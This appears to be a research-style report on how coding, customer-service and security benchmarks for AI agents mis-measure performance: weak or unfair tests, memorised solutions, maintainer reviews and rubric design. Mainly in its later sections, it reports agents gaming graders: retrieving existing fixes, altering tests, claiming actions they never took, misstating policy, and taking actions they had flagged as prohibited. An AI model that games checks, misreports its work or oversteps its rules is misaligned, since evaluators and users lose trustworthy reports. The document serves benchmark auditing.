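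Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests for 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 passing patches that agents had submitted for these problems, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. The researchers also found that the grading program that reads test results from a log often misread other text as the name of a test. Correcting this fault exposed more wrong patches, for a total of 169. That is an average of fewer than four patches for each of the 45 leaderboard entries, or less than one percentage point, but many entries had such similar scores that 11 of them changed rank.

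*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later study with some of the same authors, found a much larger number. It had language models write deliberately faulty patches that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests, or about one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

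The number of these patches that are really wrong depends on whether the new tests are fair. In the paper's main example, Django, a framework for building websites, has to pass a database password to another program. The human patch first converts the password to text. Twenty-five agents' patches don't, so they fail a new test that uses a number as the password. A careful engineer might well include the conversion, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, asks only for a change in how the password is passed on. Someone auditing for unstated requirements could object to this test on the same grounds as the ones in sympy. Brand and Denain warn that as tests get stricter, they may end up accepting only the human patch. *SWE-ABS* did use language models to find and loosen tests that were too specific, so its figure doesn't simply count differences from the human patch. It is still safer to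 take 169 as a low estimate of the wrong patches and one in five as a high one.

A project also needs more from a patch than correct behaviour. In one study, METR asked maintainers whether they would merge code that had passed the tests.

### Solutions in the training data

Contamination occurs when test problems or their solutions are in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its issues, patches and tests were public before the benchmark existed. Half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, and nearly half come from Django, whose code and release notes are widely available online.

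OpenAI first noticed the problem in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them has hidden tests that use a new Django parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and it implemented the parameter. The missing requirement makes the task unfair to a solver without that information, and largely a test of recall for a model trained on the release notes.

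To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the human patch and the tests, and it could adjust its approach across 15 turns based on what it had learned. A second model judged how much specific information each reply added beyond what the questions had supplied. Where the evidence looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the cases that OpenAI published.

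All three models had memorised at least some of the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from the changed code. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and patch, down to the line numbers, from the problem's identification number alone. GPT-5.2 was given part of one sentence from a description and returned the exact condition that the human patch had added. On its own, this is weaker evidence than the quoted comment, because the condition is a single line that a good programmer might have guessed.

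Comparing the benchmark with similar material outside it is one way to separate memory from guesswork. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) describes a comparison by Liang and colleagues in which models named the file that needed changing up to 76% of the time for benchmark problems and up to 53% for others. Models could therefore do much of what looked like recall on problems outside the benchmark too, perhaps because file names are often predictable. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) uses a finer scale. It reveals an issue piece by piece to a model that has no access to the code, and records whether the model can give the right file, the idea behind the repair or the changed lines.

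None of this shows how many problems a model passes only because it memorised them, since it might have solved them anyway. *BenchChecker* (2026) roughly estimates this by removing the problems it identifies as contaminated and recalculating the scores. The ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified lost up to 11.8% of their score. They lost more than 20% on problems rated as taking one to four hours, compared with less than 10% on shorter ones. The study concludes that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder. But the one-to-four-hour group has only about 40 problems, and longer tasks may also contain more unstated requirements that a model can meet only from memory.

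### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) as a replacement that seemed to address both problems. The benchmark, built at Scale AI, has 1,865 longer tasks, and the human patches average 107 lines of code across four files. Of these tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held back to check later whether models have been fitted to the public ones, and 276 use private code bought from startups.

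To limit contamination in the other two sets, the team took code only from projects with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. The team expected commercial AI developers to avoid training on such code. The restriction worked only partly. OpenAI's questioning method found fewer and milder cases of recall than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete patch. But by April 2026, OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 carried a footnote about evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

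To prevent false rejections, people at Scale AI rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements based on the tests. Where the tests call a function by name, the task includes that name. In this format, the pylint problem would have included an instruction to write a function called get_annotation. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the fall to tests rejecting valid solutions. Some of it probably occurred because, without the list, the models also had to work out what the users needed, which is often a large part of the job.

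The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but better models account for only part of that rise. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% in the earliest runs, which limited each attempt to 50 turns and $2. The same model scored 42.7% on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, with a limit of 250 turns and no cost limit.

### An audit carried out partly by agents

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter used each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts, to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews.

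AI agents did most of the work in one review. They had the project's code and could run the tests and study how models had failed. This let them distinguish a requirement that nobody could have known from one that a solver could infer by reading nearby code. Several agents investigated each task independently, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

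For the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task. They judged it from the description, the tests and the human patch before seeing the automated analysis, and OpenAI investigated disagreements further. The review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. The engineers' judgments about the kind of fault overlapped with those of the agent-assisted review in 74% of cases. The largest difference was over tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agent-assisted review chose in 4.1%.

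OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew the recommendation it had made five months before. The agreement between the two reviews supports that estimate fairly well, but the reviews were not fully independent. Both started from the same 286 tasks, and the engineers knew that a filter had flagged them as suspicious. OpenAI reports no review of the other 445 tasks, so it is unknown how often the filter missed faults. Engineers could have estimated this by reviewing a random sample of those tasks.

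Any faults the filter missed are most likely to be weak tests, which accept incorrect work. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are useful for finding tests that reject correct work. When a test accepts incorrect work, there is no failed attempt to investigate. *SWE-ABS* tried its method on 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and strengthened the tests about as often as on SWE-bench Verified, where it had done so for half of the problems. Yu and colleagues conclude that a benchmark can be harder for models without having better tests.

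### Passing a broken task

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% must include passes on some of them. The score corresponds to 587 of the 731 tasks, which is more than either review counted as sound. Subtracting the number of sound tasks from 587 gives the minimum number of passes on tasks that the reviewers counted as broken.

| | Agent-assisted review | Five engineers |
|---|---|---|
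| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Remaining tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Score for passing all remaining tasks and no others | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | at least 56 | at least 105 |
| Broken tasks whose main fault is weak tests | 30 | 69 |
| Passes on tasks with other faults | at least 26 | at least 36 |

These minimums assume that the model passed every sound task. If it passed only 90% of the 482 tasks that the engineers did not reject, it must have passed about 153 of the 249 broken ones.

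Weak tests, which an incomplete patch can satisfy, explain only some of these passes. Even if the model passed every task with weak tests, at least 26 passes by one count and 36 by the other came from tasks with another main fault, such as overly strict tests or missing requirements. A model may pass such tasks by guessing the expected name from the project's naming conventions, remembering the original patch, or finding the patch while working on the task. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. To prevent this in Epoch AI's own runs of SWE-bench Verified, its *SWE-bench Verified* page describes deleting the project's later history and cutting off network access. Some tasks that reviewers called broken may also just be unusually hard.

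The company Datacurve made a separate estimate from OpenAI's, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. It used an AI judge to check agents' patches for 30 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and found that the tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. At those rates a perfect model would score 76%, which is also less than models have already achieved. The 24% figure may be too high, because the sample is small, the judge may have made mistakes, and Datacurve makes a competing benchmark. Models could also score above 76% by remembering or looking up the original patch, which always passes.

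A rising score on SWE-Bench Pro can thus mean that models repair software better, or that they have become better at matching patches they were never supposed to see. Rescoring the models on only the sound tasks would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI released all of its reviewers' labels in 2024, but Ganhotra points out that it did not publish task-by-task labels for either of the 2026 audits, so outsiders cannot use those audits to rescore models. Other researchers have since produced *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a version meant to be cleaner and harder to game. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. This approach loses the original design's main saving in effort, which was that the tasks, solutions and tests already existed and only needed collecting.

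## Code judged by the people who maintain the project

Tests check what a program does when it runs. A maintainer deciding whether to merge a patch also wants to know whether other people will understand the code, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether it includes documentation and tests that will catch the bug if it returns. A patch can fall short on all of these and still get full marks on SWE-bench Verified.

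### Working code that needs more work

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described an experiment with 18 issues from two open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Developers on those projects had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each. The researchers gave the same issues to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They judged its patches by running the tests from the human programmer's patch and by reading the code.

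One issue is a request for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emojis, since a single emoji can consist of several characters. The human programmer wrote 26 tests for it, covering empty texts, negative positions and emojis with different skin tones. The tests compare the function's output with the right answer, so a function that is undocumented or very hard to read can pass all 26.

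The agent passed all of an issue's tests in 38% of its attempts. The researchers read 15 of its patches, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, two had other weaknesses such as verbose or brittle code, and one did the main job incorrectly. The 11 patches that failed the tests had faults such as poor documentation and formatting at similar rates, so passing the tests was a weak guide to the rest of a patch's quality.

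The passing patches were still useful. METR's researchers estimated that they needed an average of 26 more minutes of work each, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on an average issue. These estimates are rough because the researchers made them without the original developers. The sample was also very small, with only four patches. Even if half of all passing patches were ready to merge, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time.

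### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For a larger study in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged.

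The researchers uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, so that the maintainers could review it on GitHub as usual. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable.

Unlike in normal work, the maintainers ignored missing tests, because nobody had properly asked the agents to write any, and this helped the models. The maintainers also had to review without the project's automated checks, although the researchers told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. In the main analysis, a model succeeded on a problem only if its patch passed the tests and a maintainer accepted it.

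### The human baseline

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches, even though their own projects had merged all of them. They still rated the human patches, on average, as about 90% of the way to being mergeable. Maintainers evidently differ over finishing touches, and if they reject about a third of good human patches, they will presumably reject some good AI patches too. The raw acceptance rate would then make the models look worse than they are.

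To allow for this, METR divides each model's score by the score that human patches get from the same grader. All of the human patches pass the tests, so the models' test scores stay the same. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so a model whose patches they accept for 34% of the problems gets 34%/0.68, or 50%.

The average gap between the test score and the maintainers' score is 24.2 percentage points with this adjustment and 34.9 without it. These two gaps are enough to calculate the average scores. The adjustment divides the models' average acceptance rate, m, by 0.68, so the increase, m/0.68 − m, must equal the 10.7 points by which the gap shrinks. The average acceptance rate before the adjustment is therefore about 22.7%.

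| | Pass the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human patches | 100% | 68% | 32 points |
| Models, unadjusted | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| Models, adjusted | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 points |

So even after the adjustment, about 40% of the patches that pass the tests are not good enough to merge.

Dividing by 0.68 is the same as solving the earlier formula for grading errors with a false rejection rate of 32% and a false acceptance rate of zero. If the maintainers sometimes accepted patches they should have sent back, the models' true rate is below 33.4%. But the maintainers may also have accepted some of the human patches because they recognised them from their project's history. The true baseline would then be below 68%, and the models' rate would need a larger upward correction.

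The baseline also comes from only 47 patches. With a sample that small, the true acceptance rate could be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points, substantial even at the low end. The study's stated standard error of 2.7 points does not include this uncertainty.

### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers sorted their rejections into poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the issue, and the mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed without properly resolving the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many outright failures became patches whose main fault was code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

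The maintainers' pickiness about style does not seem to explain the gap. The researchers also tried counting a patch as passing if maintainers rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches passed, but the models' scores were still only around half of their test scores.

The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, nobody can tell whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

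The choice of grader has an even larger effect on a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded its code and 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both figures are uncertain because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality faults. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, and later ones may do better.

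The evidence that benchmarks increasingly overstate progress is weaker. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the analysis includes only models that were the best available when they came out. For scikit-learn alone, the trend runs the other way.

### Too strict and too lenient at once

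These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark a month earlier, which found faults in at least 82 of the 500 problems, mostly tests that reject valid solutions. METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue, or 3.7%.

The two samples were very different. OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, where overly strict tests are most likely. The 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, were not randomly selected, and covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, leaving out Django, the largest source of problems. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

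OpenAI's engineers considered whether the tests would reject any reasonable solution, while the maintainers considered whether a particular patch was good enough to merge. Unfair tests can therefore still be right, by the maintainers' standard, to reject an agent's patch if the patch is poor.

A larger difference is that OpenAI looked mainly at patches that failed, where the only possible grading error is a false rejection, while the maintainers read mainly patches that passed, where the only possible error is a false acceptance.

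The same set of tests can be too strict on some problems and too lenient on others. Suppose the averages from the maintainers' study hold for all 500 problems. A typical model then passes 288, but maintainers would merge only 167 of those patches, so the tests are too lenient on 121. Suppose also that the model fails all 82 problems that OpenAI found faulty, and that all 82 patches deserved to pass. The number of mergeable patches then rises to 249, which is still 39 fewer than the number that passed, so the score is too high on balance.

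As models improve, unfair tests can account for a larger share of their failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95 problems, and unfair tests could account for most of those, while many of its passes might still not satisfy a maintainer. The same set of tests can also reject good patches and accept bad ones. The pylint tests described earlier fail any patch that lacks a function named get_annotation, but they would pass a patch that has the function and is otherwise badly written.

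### A maintainer's decision as a rubric

Maintainers cannot review every patch from every new model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to write down a maintainer's judgment once and reuse it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version, which has 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source developers built these from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets the project's guidelines on testing and style and a short task description, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. It has to work out the rest from the code.

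For each task, the maintainer breaks the decision to merge into separate criteria.

| What the maintainer wants to know | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Runs tests on the patched program |
| Does it break anything or violate the project's formatting rules? | Runs the project's own build and style checks |
| Are the agent's own tests meaningful? | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
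| Does it change only what it needs to? | Limits which files and how many lines may change |
| Is the code well written? | Has a model judge read the patch against a written question |

Some of these checks have weaknesses. A new test might fail on the old code only because it calls a function that didn't exist yet, which doesn't show that the test would catch the bug. For complex tasks, the grader also has an AI model adapt the tests, or the program itself, to the names and wording the agent chose. This would solve the get_annotation problem, but a careless adaptation could also hide a real fault.

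The maintainer gives each criterion a weight and marks some as blockers, which a patch must meet for the maintainer to merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. If readability is worth 15 points out of 100 and is not a blocker, a patch that fails only readability scores 85%. If the limit on changed files is a blocker, an otherwise perfect patch that edits one file too many scores zero. The benchmark averages five attempts per task. Since no attempt can score above 100%, a model with an average of 45% must have cleared every blocker in at least 45% of its attempts.

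In one task, the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings longer than one line, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The function also writes to the error output, so the user sees the same message either way. But if somebody later changes the function to write to a file, the file will contain only the first line of each warning. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero. In a real review, the maintainer would probably leave a comment and the contributor would fix it in a few minutes.

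### Checking the rubric

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author checks whether the rubric is too lenient or too strict. The author first tries to get a passing score with an incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, and Devin also looks for loopholes. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution, and loosens the rubric if that solution fails. To check that the scores separate good work from mediocre work, the author also writes four solutions of varying quality, meant to span the range from 0 to 100%. A more experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the result, and for a random subset of tasks the researchers solve the problem themselves.

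Lu and colleagues claim that this process reduced errors by 81%, but they describe the figure inconsistently, once as a reduction in false acceptances compared with SWE-Bench Pro and once as a reduction in all grading errors compared with other leading benchmarks. They give no sample size. They also don't report how often a finished rubric gives the same verdict as a maintainer on patches nobody had seen when writing it, which would be the most direct test of the idea. A rubric might closely match its author's judgments and still differ from those of the author's colleagues, given how many merged patches the maintainers in METR's study rejected.

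### FrontierCode 2.0 and its results

Cognition has revised the benchmark twice. Version 1.1 gives an attempt zero if the model consults an online source containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps the grading method but uses more projects, larger changes and 43% more blockers.

The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the description doesn't mention but an agent should be able to infer. For example, if the description reports a bug in one part of the program and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. This is close to what made the sympy problem in SWE-bench Verified unfair, because its tests covered two issues that the description left out. A hidden requirement is fair if a solver could discover it from the code, and the maintainer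 has to judge that for each criterion.

In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged. Some of these differences may exist because the task differs from the original request. But Cognition reports that its reviews often found edge cases that the merged code handled badly, and one automated review found a security vulnerability. FrontierCode may therefore hold models to a higher standard than real projects usually apply.

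| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

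The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from about 11 points to 28, so the new version separates them much more clearly.

Cognition has a commercial interest in these numbers, because it sells coding tools and trained SWE-2, one of the models in the table. SWE-2 scored within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 at a much lower cost, and Cognition advertises the result in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also makes it hard for outsiders to check the grading. Epoch AI lists the scores but takes them from Cognition.

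Other benchmarks provide mixed evidence on whether FrontierCode 1.1 favoured SWE-2. SWE-2 trailed Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4, 27.3% to 55.8%, but led it on DeepSWE, 73.0% to 67.4%. On FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's own model fell from third place among these eight to sixth.

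## Customer service, web and security tasks in simulated environments

When an agent cancels a flight or fills in a web form, its work is a change in another system, unlike a patch, which a maintainer can judge by reading. Airlines don't want untested agents changing real bookings, so evaluators build a simulation. They control every record in it, so they can inspect the result completely. But they also have to get the records, tools and rules right, and often a simulated customer as well.

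### Inside a simulated airline

Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024 with 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each airline task starts from a database of customers, flights and reservations. The agent gets the airline's written policy and tools for searching and changing the database. Another AI model plays the customer, following a script that the agent can't see.

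In one example, the customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the agent can't change the reservation, the customer wants to cancel it and book again. The policy forbids changing a basic economy ticket, or canceling one more than 24 hours after booking. This customer booked a basic economy ticket 21 hours ago, so the agent has to refuse the change, cancel the ticket and book a new one. An agent that didn't check the booking time might refuse the cancellation too.

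When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with a target state that the designers prepared. Some tasks also require certain text in the agent's replies. The program then resets the database so that one trial can't affect the next. τ-bench also reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k trials.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to testing reliability, partly because comparing databases removes subjective judgment from the grading. The comparison always gives the same result for the same database, but its accuracy depends on the target state, and some of τ-bench's targets were wrong or far too easy to reach.

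### Why doing nothing works

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, passing 19 of the 50. In those 19, the policy forbids the request and the task requires no particular text in the reply, so a silent agent gets the same grade as one that looks up the ticket, explains the fare rules and refuses. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks. On the shop tasks, where the policy forbids fewer requests, the agent that did nothing scored 6%.

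A second trivial agent replied with the entire contents of the database. It also passed tasks whose required text was as short as "4", which brought its total to 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks.

The flaw matters even more for pass^k, because an agent that does nothing gets the same result every time. Its airline score stays at 38% for any number of trials. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models four times on each airline task. GPT-5 succeeded in all four trials on 44% of the tasks, Kimi-K2-Thinking on 28% and Mistral-Large-3 on 18%, so the do-nothing agent would have ranked second.

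Knowing when to refuse is part of the job, so deleting the 19 tasks would be a poor remedy. The grader could instead require the agent to look up the reservation and give the customer the right reason, but it would then need a way to judge the reason. An easier step is to publish the trivial agent's score beside the others. Readers would then know that an agent scoring 60% on the airline tasks, or 30 of 50, may have passed as few as 11 of the 31 tasks that require it to do something.

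### Later versions of τ-bench

Other reviewers found that many of the target states were wrong. *SABER* (2025) reports that annotation errors and underspecified tasks artificially limit scores, and it introduces a corrected version called τ-Bench Verified. Princeton University's agent leaderboard, HAL, dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks. According to HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others cancelled flights that the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that obeyed the policy would fail those tasks.

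Sierra has also extended the benchmark. The second version, τ²-bench, added 114 tasks in telephone support. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the simulated customer also has tools in these tasks, as in real technical support, so the agent has to coordinate with someone who can change things too. The third version, released in March 2026, includes more than 75 task fixes, according to the *τ-Bench* code repository. Many of the fixes came from outside Sierra, including from an audit by Amazon and contributions by Anthropic.

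Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* also describes a new banking domain, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. GPT-5.2 completed about 25% of the tasks. When Sierra gave models exactly the documents they needed, the figure rose only to 40%, so finding the information was less than half of the difficulty. Sierra attributes the rest to understanding the documents and taking the right actions. Given what reviewers found in the airline tasks, some of the remaining failures may come from errors in the answer key.

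### A checklist and an audit

Zhu and colleagues looked for such faults more widely. They collected 78 benchmarks that had either appeared in the announcements and technical reports of eight AI developers from January 2024 to March 2025 or won academic awards. They narrowed these to 17 popular benchmarks for agents, then audited ten in depth, choosing well-known open-source ones that covered a range of abilities and grading methods.

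For the audit they wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts.

| Part | Examples of what it asks |
|---|---|
| Task validity | Does the environment clear all data left by earlier runs? Can the agent reach the answers? Can an automatic solver complete every task? |
| Outcome validity | Does the target include every state a successful agent could produce? Does the grader check what should have stayed the same? Has anyone measured the model judge's accuracy? |
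| Reporting | Do the results include statistical uncertainty, human scores and the scores of trivial agents? Do the designers estimate the effect of known flaws? |

A benchmark gets one point for each item it satisfies. Seven of the ten benchmarks failed at least one item on task validity, and seven failed at least one on outcome validity. All ten fell short on reporting. Only GAIA, a test of general assistants, published a score for anything like a trivial agent. Running an agent that does nothing costs very little and would have exposed τ-bench's flaw immediately.

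The counts give minor and serious faults equal weight. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, failed on task validity only because its instructions don't give the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer, another of the seven that failed, did so because agents could change the tests.

The audit also gave benchmarks a lot of credit for what their own documentation described. SWE-bench Verified got full marks for task validity because every task came with a patch that maintainers had approved, but OpenAI later found at least 82 of its problems extremely difficult or impossible. τ-bench also got full marks for task validity, even though the audit's introduction uses the do-nothing agent as an example of a task validity failure. The scoring table counts that flaw against outcome validity instead.

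### How large the errors were

The audit's most useful results are its measurements of how far particular faults move a score.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Main fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Carries out requests on copies of websites | Answer checks accept some wrong or empty replies | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| KernelBench | Writes fast programs for graphics chips | Test inputs are too similar | About 31 points too high |
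| SWE-Lancer | Does paid freelance programming jobs | The agent can alter the tests | 100% possible with no task solved |
| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer | Live websites changed after release | 28 points too low in the browser section |

One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The answer key gives 63 minutes. An agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53, and the model judge accepted it.

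KernelBench runs each program on random inputs and compares the output with that of a reference program. One task is to subtract 2 from a number and replace any negative result with zero. If every test input lies between 0 and 1, the right output is always zero, so a program that always returns zero will pass. The inputs also varied only in value, not in size or in how the computer stored them. To estimate the effect of these weaknesses, Zhu and colleagues had a language model find possible flaws in a sample of AI-written programs and write tests for them. They checked these tests by hand and ran them on a large collection of programs from an earlier project. The 31 points therefore apply to that collection, and other models' programs might do better or worse.

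The 28% figure for OSWorld is probably too high. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser problems, which is also 28%, but an agent's score could be 28 points too low only if the agent would otherwise have solved all 13.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in web applications. For one kind of attack, the grader checked a log for signs of an attempt but didn't check whether the attempt had worked. This inflated scores by 32.5 points, which accounts for the paper's main claim that the checklist cut overestimation by 33 points. For another kind of attack, agents passed suspiciously often in trial runs. A gap in the simulated network let them reach a server directly when they were supposed to make the application contact it. Closing the gap lowered success rates by 10 points.

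These are large corrections, and security experts confirmed the reduction. But Zhu also led the team that built CVE-Bench, so the exercise shows what the checklist can do for people who know both it and the benchmark well. Someone auditing an unfamiliar simulation might mark every item as satisfied and still miss the gap in the network.

### Right results reached by breaking the rules

A check of the final state can also miss mistakes made along the way. For example, an agent might correctly cancel a ticket but tell the customer, with no basis in the policy, that a refund will arrive within a day. The agent would still pass because the database matches the target.

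Cao and colleagues at the travel-technology company Amadeus call this a corrupt success. Their procedure-aware evaluation keeps τ-bench's own verdict but counts a success only if it also meets six conditions. The agent's actions must follow the policy, and its statements about the policy must be true. It must not claim to have done something it hasn't, or invent data such as prices. It must also respect the customer's stated wishes and answer direct questions.

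By this standard, between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and on whether the task was at the airline or in the shop. The share of tasks that a model completed in all four trials fell from a range of 18% to 58% to a range of 2% to 24%, and the ranking of the models changed. Cao and colleagues read 131 cases by hand and found that GPT-5's violations were spread across several conditions, while 78% of Kimi's involved breaking or misstating the policy.

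The same reading revealed more faults in τ-bench. Some tasks did not account for every legitimate solution, and the simulated customer's behavior sometimes led to accidental successes.

Checking the path is difficult in a different way from checking the result. No program can decide whether a remark about refunds is faithful to a policy written in ordinary English, so Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, although it was also one of the three models under test. A success has to meet six conditions, so even a fairly accurate judge will reject a lot of good work. If the judge raised a false alarm 5% of the time on each condition, independently, it would reject 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, of flawless successes. A perfect agent would then pass all four trials on only 29% of tasks, not far above the best measured figure of 24%. The judge may well be more accurate than that, but the results are very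 sensitive to its error rate. The results also give an unanswered question the same weight as an unauthorised refund.

A narrower check, made each time the agent is about to change data, avoids some of this. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares it with τ²-bench's own scoring and with model judges. A program can recognise every point where the check is needed because the benchmark separates tools that read data from tools that change it. *SABER* supports checking at these points, as it found that deviations in steps that change data matter far more to success than deviations in other steps, though this is partly because of how τ-bench defines success. A false promise to a customer changes no data, so this check would also miss it.

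### Agents that cheat

Trivial agents can show what a flawed grader will accept. A capable agent may find such flaws and use them to get a high score without doing the task. This is called grader exploitation or reward hacking, and it can badly distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models can each honestly complete half of a benchmark's tasks. If one passes 1% of the remaining tasks by cheating and the other passes 50% that way, they will score 50.5% and 75%.

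An audit by the coding-tool company Cursor found Claude Opus 4.8 retrieving existing fixes for SWE-Bench Pro tasks. To measure the effect on scores, Cursor sealed the projects' history and restricted internet access. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

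Cheating is harder to distinguish from skill in security tests, because the task itself is to break into systems. UK AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of the exercise or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Every frontier model it tested tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway.

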